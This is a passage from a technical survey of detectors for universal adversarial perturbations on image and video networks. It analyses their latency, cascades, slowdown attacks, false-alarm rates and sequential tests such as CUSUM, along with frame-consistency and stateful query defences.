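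Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with the kind of patch Brown and colleagues introduced. These results are from a laptop, and results on two small embedded computers were similar.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy with patch and PatchBlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 75.4% | 0.5% | 62.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.5% | 3.0% | 68.7% |
| ViT-16 | 83.9% | 0.0% | 77.9% |

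The result for ViT-16, a vision transformer, is notable because most of the detectors described so far were built for convolutional networks. PatchBlock works only on the image, so it doesn't depend on how the network processes that image. On ResNet-50, PatchBlock reached 68.7% accuracy, compared with the 59.6% that Chattopadhyay and colleagues report for feature norm clipping, Yu and colleagues' defence that limits the length of feature vectors.

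The network YOLOv4 found 14.3% of people in INRIA images with a patch, and PatchBlock raised its average precision to 92.9%. On the CASIA images, performance rose from 17.1% to 100%. The INRIA figures match 2/14 and 13/14, which suggests the test may have included very few people.

PatchBlock does not classify whole images as attacked or clean, so these experiments yield no detection rate or false-alarm rate. It ranks the windows of every image and simplifies the most unusual ones, so it may also alter clean images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the loss of clean accuracy as minimal, but the clean accuracies in their results appear to be for the networks without PatchBlock. An operator could turn the method into a detector by comparing the network's predictions before and after the repair, as Jedi does. The false-alarm rate would then depend on how often the repair changes the predicted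 label of a clean image.

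## What real time means for a detector

A detector works in real time if its decision arrives before the system has to act. Latency is the time between an input's arrival and the decision on it, while throughput is the number of inputs handled per second. A detector that processes 100 images together in one second has a throughput of 100 images per second, an average of 10 ms per image, but its latency is at least one second for every image.

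### Deadlines and slow cases

A camera that records 60 frames a second delivers one every 16.7 ms, and a system that handles frames one at a time falls behind if each takes longer than that. At 30 frames a second, it has 33.3 ms. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, give rough latency budgets of tens of milliseconds for driving perception and hundreds for content moderation and biometric authentication. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that no single deadline suits every vehicle, because the acceptable delay depends on factors such as speed and braking distance. The protected network also uses part of the available time. If it takes 12 ms of a 16.7 ms interval, a detector that runs afterwards has 4.7 ms left.

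An average can hide missed deadlines. Suppose a detector processing 60 frames a second takes 5 ms on 98% of frames and 60 ms on the other 2%. The average is 6.1 ms, well below the 16.7 ms deadline. But each slow frame also delays the frames behind it, and the next three finish more than 16.7 ms after they arrive. Each slow frame therefore causes four missed deadlines, and slow frames occur more than once a second.

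In their survey, Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the median latency together with the 95th and 99th percentiles. In this example, the median is 5 ms and the 99th percentile is 60 ms. For a hard deadline, engineers need the worst-case execution time, an upper limit for any possible input. Percentiles measured on a test set do not provide that limit, particularly if an attacker chooses the inputs.

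### Blocking the output or raising an alarm later

Zhang and colleagues describe a blocking design, "detection-then-refuse", in which the system releases the classifier's answer only if the detector accepts the input. Otherwise it uses a fallback, such as human review of an upload, a second proof of identity or a safe stop. The alternative is to act on the answer at once and let the detector raise an alarm later. If the network takes tₙ and the detector takes t_d, the delay before the system acts is:

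- tₙ + t_d if the detector runs before or after the network and blocks the output
- the larger of tₙ and t_d if they run side by side and the system waits for both
- tₙ if the system doesn't wait for the detector

In the last case, the system acts on unchecked outputs until the alarm arrives. If the camera records 60 frames a second and the detector takes 2 s, that delay spans about 120 frames, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 56 m in that time. To keep up, the detector must process about 120 frames at once or check only some of them.

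A late alarm is more useful against a universal perturbation than against a per-input one, because the same pattern will probably appear again. An operator who learns of the attack after two seconds can still limit the damage. But a late alarm is little help where a single error can cause serious harm, as when a face-recognition gate opens for the wrong person.

A detector's design limits when it can run. PatchBlock has to finish before the network starts, because it repairs the image that the network receives. TaintRadar cannot start until the network has made a prediction. HyperNeuron could compute its score for block 3.0 while the network is still processing the later blocks, but it cannot compute its score for block 4.2 until the network has processed that block, which is the last.

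### HyperNeuron's 0.86 milliseconds

Co and colleagues timed HyperNeuron on batches of 64 images, running ResNet50 on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and the detector on the CPU.

| | ResNet50 alone | With block 3.0 detector | With block 4.2 detector | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per batch | 75.5 ms | 110.0 ms | 108.3 ms | 130.8 ms |
| Added time per batch | – | 34.5 ms | 32.7 ms | 55.3 ms |
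| Added time divided by 64 | – | 0.54 ms | 0.51 ms | 0.86 ms |

The published latency of 0.86 ms per image is the 55.3 ms that both detectors add to a batch, divided by the 64 images in the batch. This figure actually measures throughput, which fell from 847 to 489 images per second.

The delay is much longer for a single camera at 60 frames a second, which needs 64/60 = 1.07 s to produce a batch of 64 frames. The first frame waits 1.05 s for the last one to arrive and another 0.13 s for processing, so its result comes about 1.18 s after it was recorded. The last frame's result takes 131 ms, or nearly eight frame intervals. Co and colleagues consider HyperNeuron suitable for video at up to 60 frames a second and call the added 55 ms negligible, but that is more than three frame intervals.

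A live system would process frames singly or in small batches, and the table doesn't show how long that takes. Part of the 55.3 ms is probably fixed overhead for each batch, such as starting the transfer of data from the graphics card to the CPU. The published average is consistent with an overhead of 10 ms or 20 ms, for example. With 10 ms, the other 45.3 ms would come to 0.7 ms per image, and a single frame would take 10.7 ms. With 20 ms, a single frame would take 20.6 ms and miss the 16.7 ms deadline even before counting ResNet50's own time.

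The throughput figure is more useful for a server that receives images from many sources. At 489 images per second, the same equipment could just keep up with eight cameras at 60 frames a second. A batch would then fill in 0.13 s, and the longest delay would be about 0.26 s, which would be acceptable for moderating uploads but not for driving.

### Comparing published running times

The table lists published computing requirements for detectors and related defences. Randomized smoothing, a slower method with a mathematical guarantee, classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote. Zhang and colleagues used 576 copies.

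| Method | Published cost | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| HyperNeuron, both detectors | 55.3 ms added per batch of 64 | CPU, with ResNet50 on an RTX 2080 Ti |
| SentiNet | about 2 s | "similar hardware", according to Co and colleagues |
| Locally optimal test | at least 100 times faster than the Perturbation Rectifying Network | – |
| Perturbation Forgery | 4.85 s per 100 images | – |
| PatchBlock, with ResNet-50 | 74 ms per image | laptop CPU |
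| PatchBlock, with ResNet-50 | 204 ms per image | Jetson Orin CPU |
| PatchBlock, with ResNet-50 | 318 ms per image | Jetson Orin Nano CPU |
| Certified detector, two basic versions | 190 ms and 421 ms per image | one V100 graphics card |
| Randomized smoothing | 3,757 ms per image | one V100 graphics card |

These figures cannot all be ranked together. *Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* gives the speed of its locally optimal test as a ratio, which can't be converted to milliseconds without the rectifying network's running time. Co and colleagues give SentiNet's 2 s as a time per batch in one place, and elsewhere compare it with HyperNeuron's 55 ms for 64 images. If both times are for batches of the same size, HyperNeuron is 36 times faster. If SentiNet needs 2 s for every image, HyperNeuron has about 2,300 times its throughput.

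Wang et al.'s Perturbation Forgery compares five detectors by the time each takes to process 100 ImageNet images. Its own detector averages 48.5 ms per image, which is surprisingly slow for what is, at detection time, an ordinary image classifier. ResNet50 took only 1.2 ms per image in HyperNeuron's tests, though much of the difference may come from hardware, batch size or the time needed to load images. The comparison is still informative about the other detectors. EPSAD, which uses a diffusion model, took 396.8 s for the same 100 images, 82 times as long as Perturbation Forgery's detector, but its AUC against one common attack was almost the same (0.992, compared with 0.993).

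The certified detector is slow because it repeatedly alters each input to estimate how quickly the network's output can change. It is 9 to 20 times faster than randomized smoothing, depending on the version. Versions that certify more inputs take 451 ms and 765 ms. These times exceed the tens of milliseconds that Zhang and colleagues allow for driving, though they could suit content moderation. They were measured on a V100, a GPU from 2017, so newer hardware would reduce them.

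Comparing each defence's running time with that of the network it protects, on the same machine, partly corrects for differences in hardware. HyperNeuron adds 73% to ResNet50's running time for a full batch. PatchBlock takes 2.1 to 5.5 times as long as the network, depending on the network and device. These ratios still vary between machines, because both methods use the CPU while the network uses the GPU, and the relative speed of the two differs from one machine to another.

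PatchBlock also shows how a system can maintain throughput without reducing latency. On the Jetson Orin, an embedded computer, ResNet-50 takes 61 ms per image and PatchBlock takes 204 ms. The CPU can repair one image while the graphics processor classifies another, but if it repairs them one at a time, the system handles only 4.9 images per second, compared with 16.3 without PatchBlock. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore repair two to four images together. If repairing four took no longer than repairing one, PatchBlock would no longer be the bottleneck, but each image would still take at least 265 ms to pass through both stages.

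Person detection takes longer because the images are larger. PatchBlock needs about 0.33 s per image on the laptop and 1.38 s on the Jetson Orin Nano, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe as feasible for real-time use. That might be true for a security camera that samples a frame every few seconds, but not for a vehicle. PatchBlock is still faster than the two similar defences in their comparison, taking 0.32 s per image versus 0.43 s for ODDR and 1.13 s for Jedi. It also uses about a third as much energy as Jedi, which matters on a battery-powered device.

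### Cascades

Co and colleagues suggest using HyperNeuron as a pre-filter for slower defences. In such a cascade, a cheap test checks every input and passes only the suspicious ones to an expensive test. If the cheap test takes c₁, the expensive one takes c₂ and a share q of inputs goes on to the expensive test, the average cost is

c = c₁ + q c₂, where q = (1 − π)a + πd

Here π is the share of inputs that carry a perturbation, and a and d are the cheap test's false-alarm and detection rates.

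Suppose that HyperNeuron takes 0.86 ms per image, SentiNet takes 2 s per image and there is no attack. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the average cost is 0.86 + 0.05 × 2,000 = 101 ms. This is 20 times cheaper than running SentiNet on everything, but still six times longer than a frame interval at 60 frames a second. Three frames a second would go to SentiNet, giving it six seconds of work every second, so its queue would grow without limit. For a single copy of the expensive test to keep up with r inputs per second, the cascade has to satisfy

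r q c₂ < 1

In this example, q must therefore be below 0.83%. A second test that took 30 ms would avoid this difficulty because it would run only 9% of the time, and detection would take 2.4 ms on average.

The average is again a poor guide to the inputs that matter most. A flagged input takes at least c₁ + c₂, so a blocking system with a strict deadline needs a fallback while the slow test runs. The cascade also cannot detect anything the fast test misses. Co and colleagues report that HyperNeuron detects 94.9% of large patches, compared with 98.5% for SentiNet in a similar experiment, both at about 5% false alarms. A cascade of the two would detect at most 94.9%. Its advantage over HyperNeuron alone is that SentiNet can clear some of HyperNeuron's false alarms. An operator could lower the fast test's threshold to miss fewer attacks, but q would rise.

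The time saved also depends on attacks being rare. If someone puts a patch in front of the camera and every frame contains it, q rises to about 95% and the average time to 1.9 s. The patch doesn't have to fool the network to have this effect, because HyperNeuron also flags failed attacks.

### Universal perturbations that slow a system down

Some attackers aim to delay a system's output instead of changing it. Many object detectors propose a large set of overlapping boxes, then remove duplicates using non-maximum suppression. This step may have to compare every pair of boxes, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes *Phantom Sponges*, a universal perturbation that creates many false boxes while preserving the correct detections, so an operator who monitors only accuracy might not notice the attack.

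Total processing time does not grow in proportion to the number of boxes. A later attack, Groundswell, increased the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000 but the total time per image only from 15.2 ms to 41.4 ms. The practical threat is also disputed. Monteuuis and colleagues re-evaluated four attacks on 15 versions of the object detector YOLO and found that they did not transfer between versions or sizes, and that the *Phantom Sponges* perturbation failed on images from another dataset. They concluded that the attacks could not exceed a budget of 100 to 500 ms when suppression ran on a graphics processor. According to Gu and colleagues, they based this conclusion on timing suppression with artificial numbers of boxes, not on running every attack on every device. The conclusion also leaves open whether the attacks could make a detector miss a 33 ms deadline.

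Newer object detectors omit non-maximum suppression and do the same amount of work on every image. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can still overload the next stage, the tracker, which matches detections to objects from earlier frames. With T tracked objects and D detections, the tracker must fill a table of T × D possible matches. False detections increase D immediately, and some become tracked objects that increase T in later frames.

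TrackFlood uses a separate universal perturbation for each of three object detectors and was tested on 593 frames of driving video that were not used to compute the perturbations. All timings come from a Jetson AGX Orin. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8, the total time with the tracker ByteTrack rose by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47, and no frame missed the 33 ms deadline. With a budget of 32, the worst combination took 13.5 times as long as normal and missed every deadline. Detection time itself stayed within 1% of normal throughout. The smaller budget is close to the usual one for masks, so at that size the attack is a moderate nuisance on this hardware. It also requires full knowledge of the object detector and access to the digital image.

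None of the running times compared above were measured on inputs designed to slow a detector down, and such inputs could affect some detectors more than others. For a given network and image size, HyperNeuron and the locally optimal test do the same arithmetic on every image, so a perturbation cannot increase their computation. The certified detector's running time depends on the input because its search stops early if the prediction changes, but the search takes at most ten steps. SpaNN groups the positions that respond strongly in an early layer, so a pattern that produced more of them could increase its computation.

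A cascade is the most exposed to slowdown attacks, because the result of its quick first test determines how much work follows. Networks that save time by stopping early on easy images have the same weakness. The survey describes DeepSloth, an attack on a network split between a small device and a remote server. The attack sent at least 96% of inputs to the server and raised average latency on one dataset from 0.5 ms to about 11 ms. An attacker could similarly flood a cascaded detector with inputs that only need to trigger the quick test.

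The usual defence is to limit the work that enters the computationally intensive stage. Gu and colleagues tested this by capping the number of detections passed to the tracker. For YOLO26, a cap of ten reduced the slowdown from 1.17 to 1.10 and kept 95% of the detections on clean frames, while a cap of five reduced it to 1.03 but kept only 67%. They did not test the cap against an attacker who knew about it and could give false detections higher confidence than real ones.

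In a cascade, the equivalent is a limit on how many inputs per second go to the computationally heavy test. The operator has to decide what happens to suspicious inputs above the limit. If the system accepts them, an attacker can fill the queue with decoys and send the real attack after them. If it rejects them, an attacker can use decoys to block legitimate inputs or keep a vehicle in its fallback mode.

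## False alarms and evidence pooled over many inputs

Researchers usually test detectors at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. At that rate, a detector that checks every frame from a camera recording 60 frames a second would raise about three false alarms a second, or about 259,000 a day. A detector for such a camera needs either a much lower false-alarm rate on single images or a way to combine evidence from many images.

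### How many alarms are real

By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

P(perturbed | alarm) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)a]

where π is the share of inputs that carry a perturbation, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate. Suppose that an attacker perturbs one input in 10,000 and the detector catches 95% of perturbed inputs. For every 10,000 inputs, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 500 clean ones and, on average, 0.95 perturbed ones. Only about 0.2% of its alarms are real. If the false-alarm rate were 1 in 100,000, the same inputs would cause only 0.1 false alarms on average, and about 90% of alarms would be real.

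This comparison assumes that the detection rate stays at 95%, but a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. If scores follow normal distributions, a detector that catches 95% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5% has mean scores for clean and perturbed inputs that are 3.29 standard deviations apart. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the same detector would catch only about 16% of attacks, and 62% of its alarms would be real. To keep catching 95%, it would need a separation of 5.91 standard deviations.

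The base rate π also averages over very different situations. A camera may go years without an attack and then have a patch in view for a whole minute. Every alarm before that minute is false, and nearly every alarm during it is real. A single alarm looks the same during an attack as at any other time, but a long series of alarms looks different.

### Measuring a very low false-alarm rate

The AUC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 0.1% make up one thousandth of that range, so a detector that detected nothing at those rates would lose at most 0.001 of AUC.

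HyperNeuron's AUC against one mask was 0.95. A detector with this AUC and normally distributed scores would catch 2.6% of perturbed images at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Another detector with the same AUC would catch 90% at that rate if it gave 90% of perturbed images higher scores than any clean image and could not distinguish the rest from clean images. Co and colleagues report many of their results as AUCs and set their thresholds for 5% false alarms, so it is unclear which of these cases HyperNeuron resembles.

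Measuring such a low rate takes many clean samples. If the true rate is a, the chance of no false alarms in n independent samples is (1 − a)ⁿ, or about e^(−an). This is about 5% when an = 3, so a test with no alarms shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a detector's rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 clean samples without an alarm. The 50,000 ImageNet validation images can at best show that the rate is below 6 in 100,000, which would still allow up to 311 false alarms a day on the camera.

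A camera records 300,000 frames in 83 minutes, but these frames are far from independent. Counting each burst of alarms as one event and measuring bursts per day is more useful. If bursts occur independently, T days without one show that the rate is below about 3/T per day. Three days without a burst would therefore be enough to show a rate below about one per day, but only under the conditions of those three days.

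### When the clean inputs change

An operator sets the threshold using clean inputs, but later inputs may differ from them, for example because it gets dark, someone replaces a camera, or users start uploading screenshots instead of photographs. Low false-alarm rates are especially sensitive to such changes. The table shows this for two thresholds in the normal model.

| Change in clean scores | Threshold set for 5% | Threshold set for 1 in 100,000 |
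|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Average rises by half a standard deviation | 12.6% | 8 in 100,000 |
| Spread grows by a fifth | 8.5% | 19 in 100,000 |

The false-alarm rate rises at most 2.5-fold with the looser threshold but 8-fold or 19-fold with the stricter one. Real changes can be larger. Yun and colleagues' layer-comparison detector, set for a 5% false-alarm rate, flagged 79% of harmless pixelated images.

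HyperNeuron is vulnerable to this problem because it compares each activation with its mean and standard deviation on trusted images. If darkness changes the usual activations, the z-scores no longer measure how unusual an image is for a camera at night. An operator could keep separate baselines for day and night, but each would need a large set of clean samples. Continuously updating the baseline would reduce the work of collecting these samples, but a perturbation present during the updates could become part of the baseline.

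Alarms caused by drift can still be useful. Co and colleagues point out that monitoring can reveal changes in the data as well as attacks, and a network may be unreliable on unfamiliar images even if nobody has tampered with them. For these alarms, though, an operator may need to retrain the network or clean a lens instead of looking for an attacker.

### The cost of responding

The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on what the system does after each alarm. A face-recognition gate that handles 2,000 people a day could ask for a PIN after each alarm, which would inconvenience 100 of them at a 5% false-alarm rate. Reviewing the camera's 259,000 daily alarms by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take 2,160 hours, or 270 eight-hour shifts. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the camera would raise about 52 alarms a day, which one person could review in 26 minutes.

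Let C_f be the cost of responding to a clean input and C_m the cost of accepting a perturbed one. If p is the probability that a flagged input is perturbed, responding is worthwhile when

p C_m > (1 − p) C_f

If accepting an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary PIN request, requesting a PIN is worthwhile whenever the probability p that the alarm is real exceeds 0.1%, so an alarm with a 0.2% chance of being real justifies the request. If an unnecessary response is a tenth as harmful as a missed attack, as an emergency stop might be, p has to exceed 9%.

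Zhang and colleagues, who developed the certified detector timed above, argue that a self-driving system can tolerate false alarms by stopping safely. They report a false-alarm rate of 3.6% on one vision transformer and 93.6% on another network with a larger perturbation budget. Even at 3.6%, a system processing 60 frames a second would refuse about two frames every second, so a vehicle that stopped after each refusal could never drive. The vehicle needs a milder first response, such as ignoring the frame and relying on other sensors, and should stop only if the alarms continue.

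An attacker may also cause alarms deliberately, as with the decoys that can overload a cascade. Even without a cascade, repeated alarms could keep stopping a vehicle or lead an operator to raise the threshold or switch the detector off. A less drastic response to alarms and confirmation from another sensor both limit this harm, but no threshold prevents it entirely. A low false-alarm rate on ordinary images gives no protection because the attacker chooses the images.

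### Adding up the evidence

An attacker who reuses a universal perturbation gives the defender repeated chances to detect it. Suppose that a detector's scores have a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 0 on clean inputs and d on perturbed ones. The sum of n independent scores has an average of 0 or nd. The variances add up to n, so the standard deviation of the sum is √n. The separation is therefore

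nd / √n = d√n

Quadrupling the number of inputs doubles the separation. The table shows the detection rate for a weak detector (d = 1) with its threshold set to allow one false alarm in 100,000 sums.

| Independent inputs added | Separation | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.2% |
| 9 | 3 | 10% |
| 16 | 4 | 40% |
| 25 | 5 | 77% |
| 36 | 6 | 96% |

In the 225-pixel example, the known-pattern test had a separation of 3 and caught about 46% of perturbed images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Pooling four independent images would raise the separation to 6 and the detection rate to 99.8%.

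Adding scores helps detect any attack that affects many inputs, even if the perturbation changes each time. A universal perturbation should leave a similar trace in every input, so a detector can gain more by averaging the traces before computing a score. In HyperNeuron, the highest 1% of 1,024 z-scores would average about 2.7 on a clean image by chance. Averaging each feature map's z-score over nine unrelated images would reduce this figure to about 0.9, because different maps would be high in each image. A map that the pattern raised by 3 in every image would still average about 3. Co and colleagues did not test this, because their algorithm scores each image separately.

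### Five alarms in a row

A simpler way to pool evidence is to wait for several consecutive alarms. If alarms on clean frames were independent, the chance of five in a row at a 5% false-alarm rate would be

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. The camera would have about 1.6 such runs a day instead of 259,000 single alarms. With a 95% detection rate, the chance of five alarms on the first five perturbed frames is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the attack continues, the rule needs 5.8 frames on average, which is about a tenth of a second.

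The rule wastes some evidence because it treats a frame just above the threshold like one far above it. In the normal model, adding the five scores would catch 99% of attacks within the first five frames at the same false-alarm rate.

Consecutive frames are not independent, though. If a reflection triggers an alarm in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose the detector still flags 5% of clean frames, but an alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The chance that five given frames all cause alarms is then

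0.05 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 3.3%

This is about 100,000 times higher than if false alarms were independent. The camera would have about 17,000 separate runs a day of at least five false alarms. Misses also cluster, because a scene that hides a perturbation in one frame will probably hide it in the next.

Correlation limits the benefit of adding scores too. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the separation becomes

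d √( n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

With a correlation of 0.9, 60 frames provide as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones, so one second of video is hardly better than a single image. Adding more frames cannot raise the separation above d/√ρ. Correlation usually fades with time, so frames taken several seconds apart are more useful, but the detector then takes longer to respond.

The best rule also depends on how the system uses the frames. *PAT* (2021) describes a detector that calls a video adversarial when it flags at least three frames, consecutive or not. Its AUC for whole videos was 0.942. With a fixed count, longer clean videos are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If false alarms occurred independently on 5% of frames, about 32% of clean 40-frame videos would contain at least three.

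*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes a detector for driving systems that raises an alarm only if every frame in a sequence looks perturbed. The system's tracker keeps an object for a set number of frames after the object detector loses it, so a shorter attack may have no effect on driving. This reasoning doesn't apply to a network that classifies a whole clip at once. *Just One Moment* (2020) computes universal perturbations that alter only one frame of each video given to an action-recognition network, so a rule that waits for five alarms in a row would never detect them.

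### Sequential tests

A fixed window has to be long enough to detect weak perturbations, which makes it slow against strong ones. The cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids choosing a window. It adds up evidence as inputs arrive and returns to zero whenever the total becomes negative:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − d/2)

Here sₜ is the score of input t, and the test raises an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a limit h. Because d/2 is the midpoint between the average scores of clean and perturbed inputs, subtracting it means Cₜ tends to fall on clean inputs and rise on perturbed ones.

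In the following example, d is 2 and h is 4. An attack starts at frame 5.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Cumulative sum | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

CUSUM detects the attack at its fourth frame. A single-frame test with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have missed it, because no score exceeds that test's threshold of 3.09.

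A higher limit h causes fewer false alarms but longer delays. For independent, normally distributed scores, the average time between false alarms is at least e^(dh) frames. In the example that is about 3,000 frames, or 50 seconds at 60 frames a second. The total grows by d/2 per perturbed frame on average, so if T is the required number of frames between false alarms, the average delay is roughly

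2 ln T / d²

For one false alarm a day, T is 5,184,000. The delay is then about 8 frames when d is 2 and about 31 when d is 1. Reducing false alarms tenfold adds only 1.2 frames to the delay when d is 2 and 4.6 when d is 1. Raising the threshold for single images is a much worse way to reduce false alarms, because the detector then misses more attacks altogether.

These figures also rely on independent frames and a stable baseline. If nightfall raised the average clean score above d/2, the total would drift upwards and eventually cause a false alarm. An operator could apply the test to more widely spaced frames and reset the baseline when conditions change.

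*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses windows of inputs instead of a running total. It measures the difference between the inputs in each window and a reference set of clean images, to test whether both could come from the same distribution. To set the threshold for this difference, it repeatedly pools the two sets, splits them at random and recomputes the difference. The threshold is the value that only a chosen share of these random splits exceeds, which controls the false-alarm rate.

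An established version of this test compares the average features of the two sets. It detected 59% of windows with 20 adversarial images, 78% with 50 and 91% with 100. Zhou and colleagues instead compare how widely the features are spread and how they respond to small random noise. With ten images per window and a perturbation budget of about 4 on the 0–255 scale, their test detected nearly every attack. They also tested windows in which only 20% of images were adversarial.

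Zhou and colleagues describe attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image, and they look for images that lie near a decision boundary and respond strongly to noise. Universal perturbations might not produce these signs, because a universal pattern can dominate an image and produce a stable prediction.

The test controls the false-alarm rate per window, and only if clean windows come from the same distribution as the reference set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can also trigger the test. Ten consecutive frames of one street are much more alike than ten images from a varied reference set, so the guarantee does not apply directly to a camera. Even if it did, a 5% rate over non-overlapping ten-frame windows would cause about 26,000 false alarms a day at 60 frames a second.

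### Consistency between video frames

Several video detectors use earlier frames to predict what the current one should look like. The best tested is *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019), which works in three steps.

1. It estimates how each part of the picture moved between an earlier frame and the current one.
2. It shifts the earlier frame accordingly to create a "pseudo frame", a prediction of the current one.
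3. It runs the protected network on both and flags the current frame if the outputs differ too much.

Xiao and colleagues report detection rates above 95% and running times of 30 to 400 ms, longer than the 16.7 ms between frames at 60 frames a second. They computed each perturbation for a single frame, so it should not work equally well on the prediction from another.

In their supplement, comparing a frame with three earlier frames instead of one raised the AUC from 0.835 to 0.912 against the strongest attack on object detection, and using five raised it to 0.952. If the scores were normally distributed, five independent comparisons would have raised it to about 0.985, and the actual gain is equivalent to only 2.9. For human-pose estimation, the AUC rose from 0.963 to 0.967, equivalent to little more than one independent comparison. Older frames also give less accurate predictions, so correlation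 between the comparisons may not be the only reason the gains fell short.

The main test of *AdvIT* on universal perturbations is in *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, by Xie, Wang and colleagues. They used two networks and two video collections to test it against their own attack, U3D, and an earlier universal attack, C-DUP. C-DUP, introduced in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018), adds a short, precomputed clip of perturbations to a live stream. *AdvIT* had AUCs of 0.972 to 0.987 against C-DUP but only 0.542 to 0.648 against U3D. It detected 10% to 22% of U3D videos, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 5%. The false-alarm rates are rough because each collection contributed only 100 clean videos, but the difference between the two attacks is too large for that to matter.

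Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to continuity. U3D changes smoothly from frame to frame, so earlier frames can be used to predict both the perturbation and the scene. C-DUP disrupts this continuity. Universality alone therefore doesn't determine whether *AdvIT* works. *AdvIT* should also have difficulty with an unchanging mask on a stationary camera, because the pseudo frame would contain the same mask, and with a patch on an object, because the patch moves with the scene.

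Other universal attacks on video differ in how they change over time. *Adversarial Threats to DeepFake Detection* (2020) adds one fixed pattern to every frame of any video. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (2020) describes a flickering pattern that had a fooling rate of 83% even when it was not synchronised with the video. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) uses a pattern that differs between frames. A fixed pattern is the best case for adding up evidence but may be the worst for *AdvIT*, which should detect a changing pattern more easily.

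PercepGuard (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) checks whether an object's movement fits its label. An object labelled "person" that moves like a car is suspicious. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested PercepGuard against a patterned umbrella that interferes with cameras following a person. One printed pattern has to work across many frames, so the attack comes close to a universal patch. PercepGuard flagged a basic version of the pattern at a high rate but another version only 2.8% of the time, below the 5% false-alarm rate previously reported for harmless objects. The second version evidently produced movement that fit the object's label.

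A self-driving car can also compare images from different cameras. *AD$^2$* (2026) describes a detector that combines images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. It learns from labelled examples to recognise disagreements between views and sudden changes over time. A mask on a single lens might appear in consecutive frames from that camera but not in the other cameras' images, so comparing cameras could help detect it. The comparison should be less useful against a patch on a road sign that every camera can see.

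### Remembering earlier queries

An online service can compare an input with earlier ones even if they are not frames of a video. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) uses such comparisons to detect attackers who find a perturbation by querying the service with many slightly different versions of the same picture.

For each user, the detector stores recent queries in a compressed form that keeps similar-looking images close together. It measures the average distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours and raises an alarm if that distance is too small. After an alarm, it can clear the stored queries, and the service cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, fifty times lower than the usual 5%, and note that real services may need an even lower rate. At 0.1%, a user who sent 1,000 independent, harmless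 queries would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm.

On CIFAR-10, one attack needed an average of 325,200 queries and caused 6,377 alarms, while another needed 14,720 and caused 288. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that a detector that needs 50 stored queries can raise at most one alarm for every 51 queries it receives. Dividing the query counts by 51 gives almost exactly the reported alarm counts, so the detector raised nearly every alarm it could.

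*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) criticises the method for flagging fewer than 2% of an attack's queries. The rate is low mainly because the method clears its stored queries, which leaves one flag in every 51 queries (1.96%), and not because the detector failed to recognise the rest. The low rate still matters if an attacker can continue from another account.

*Blacklight* avoids this by keeping its records after an alarm. It computes a small set of short codes, called hash values, from samples of each image, and flags a query that shares enof them with an earlier one, since slightly different versions of a picture have many values in common. *Blacklight* usually detected an attack within two to six queries and flagged more than 90% of queries in all but one of the attacks tested. When the service rejected flagged queries, persistent attackers never succeeded, whereas they succeeded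 78% to 100% of the time against Chen and colleagues' detector. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper limits on the detection rates of such methods for a given false-alarm rate.

Each attack in these experiments tried to build an adversarial version of one picture, so neither Chen and colleagues nor Li, Shan and colleagues tested universal perturbations. Chen and colleagues state that their method cannot detect attacks computed entirely offline, and a universal perturbation computed on another network can be such an attack. The closest case is adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker uses a single pattern to make a network perform a different task. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* applies Chen and colleagues' detector to attackers who search for this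 pattern through queries.

Once the attacker has the pattern, looking for similar pictures is little help. If the same mask δ is added to two different images, the difference between them is

(x₁ + δ) − (x₂ + δ) = x₁ − x₂

apart from clipping. The mask cancels, and the images are no closer in pixel values than before. A patch in the same position makes them slightly more alike, but one covering 16% of the picture leaves the other 84% unchanged.

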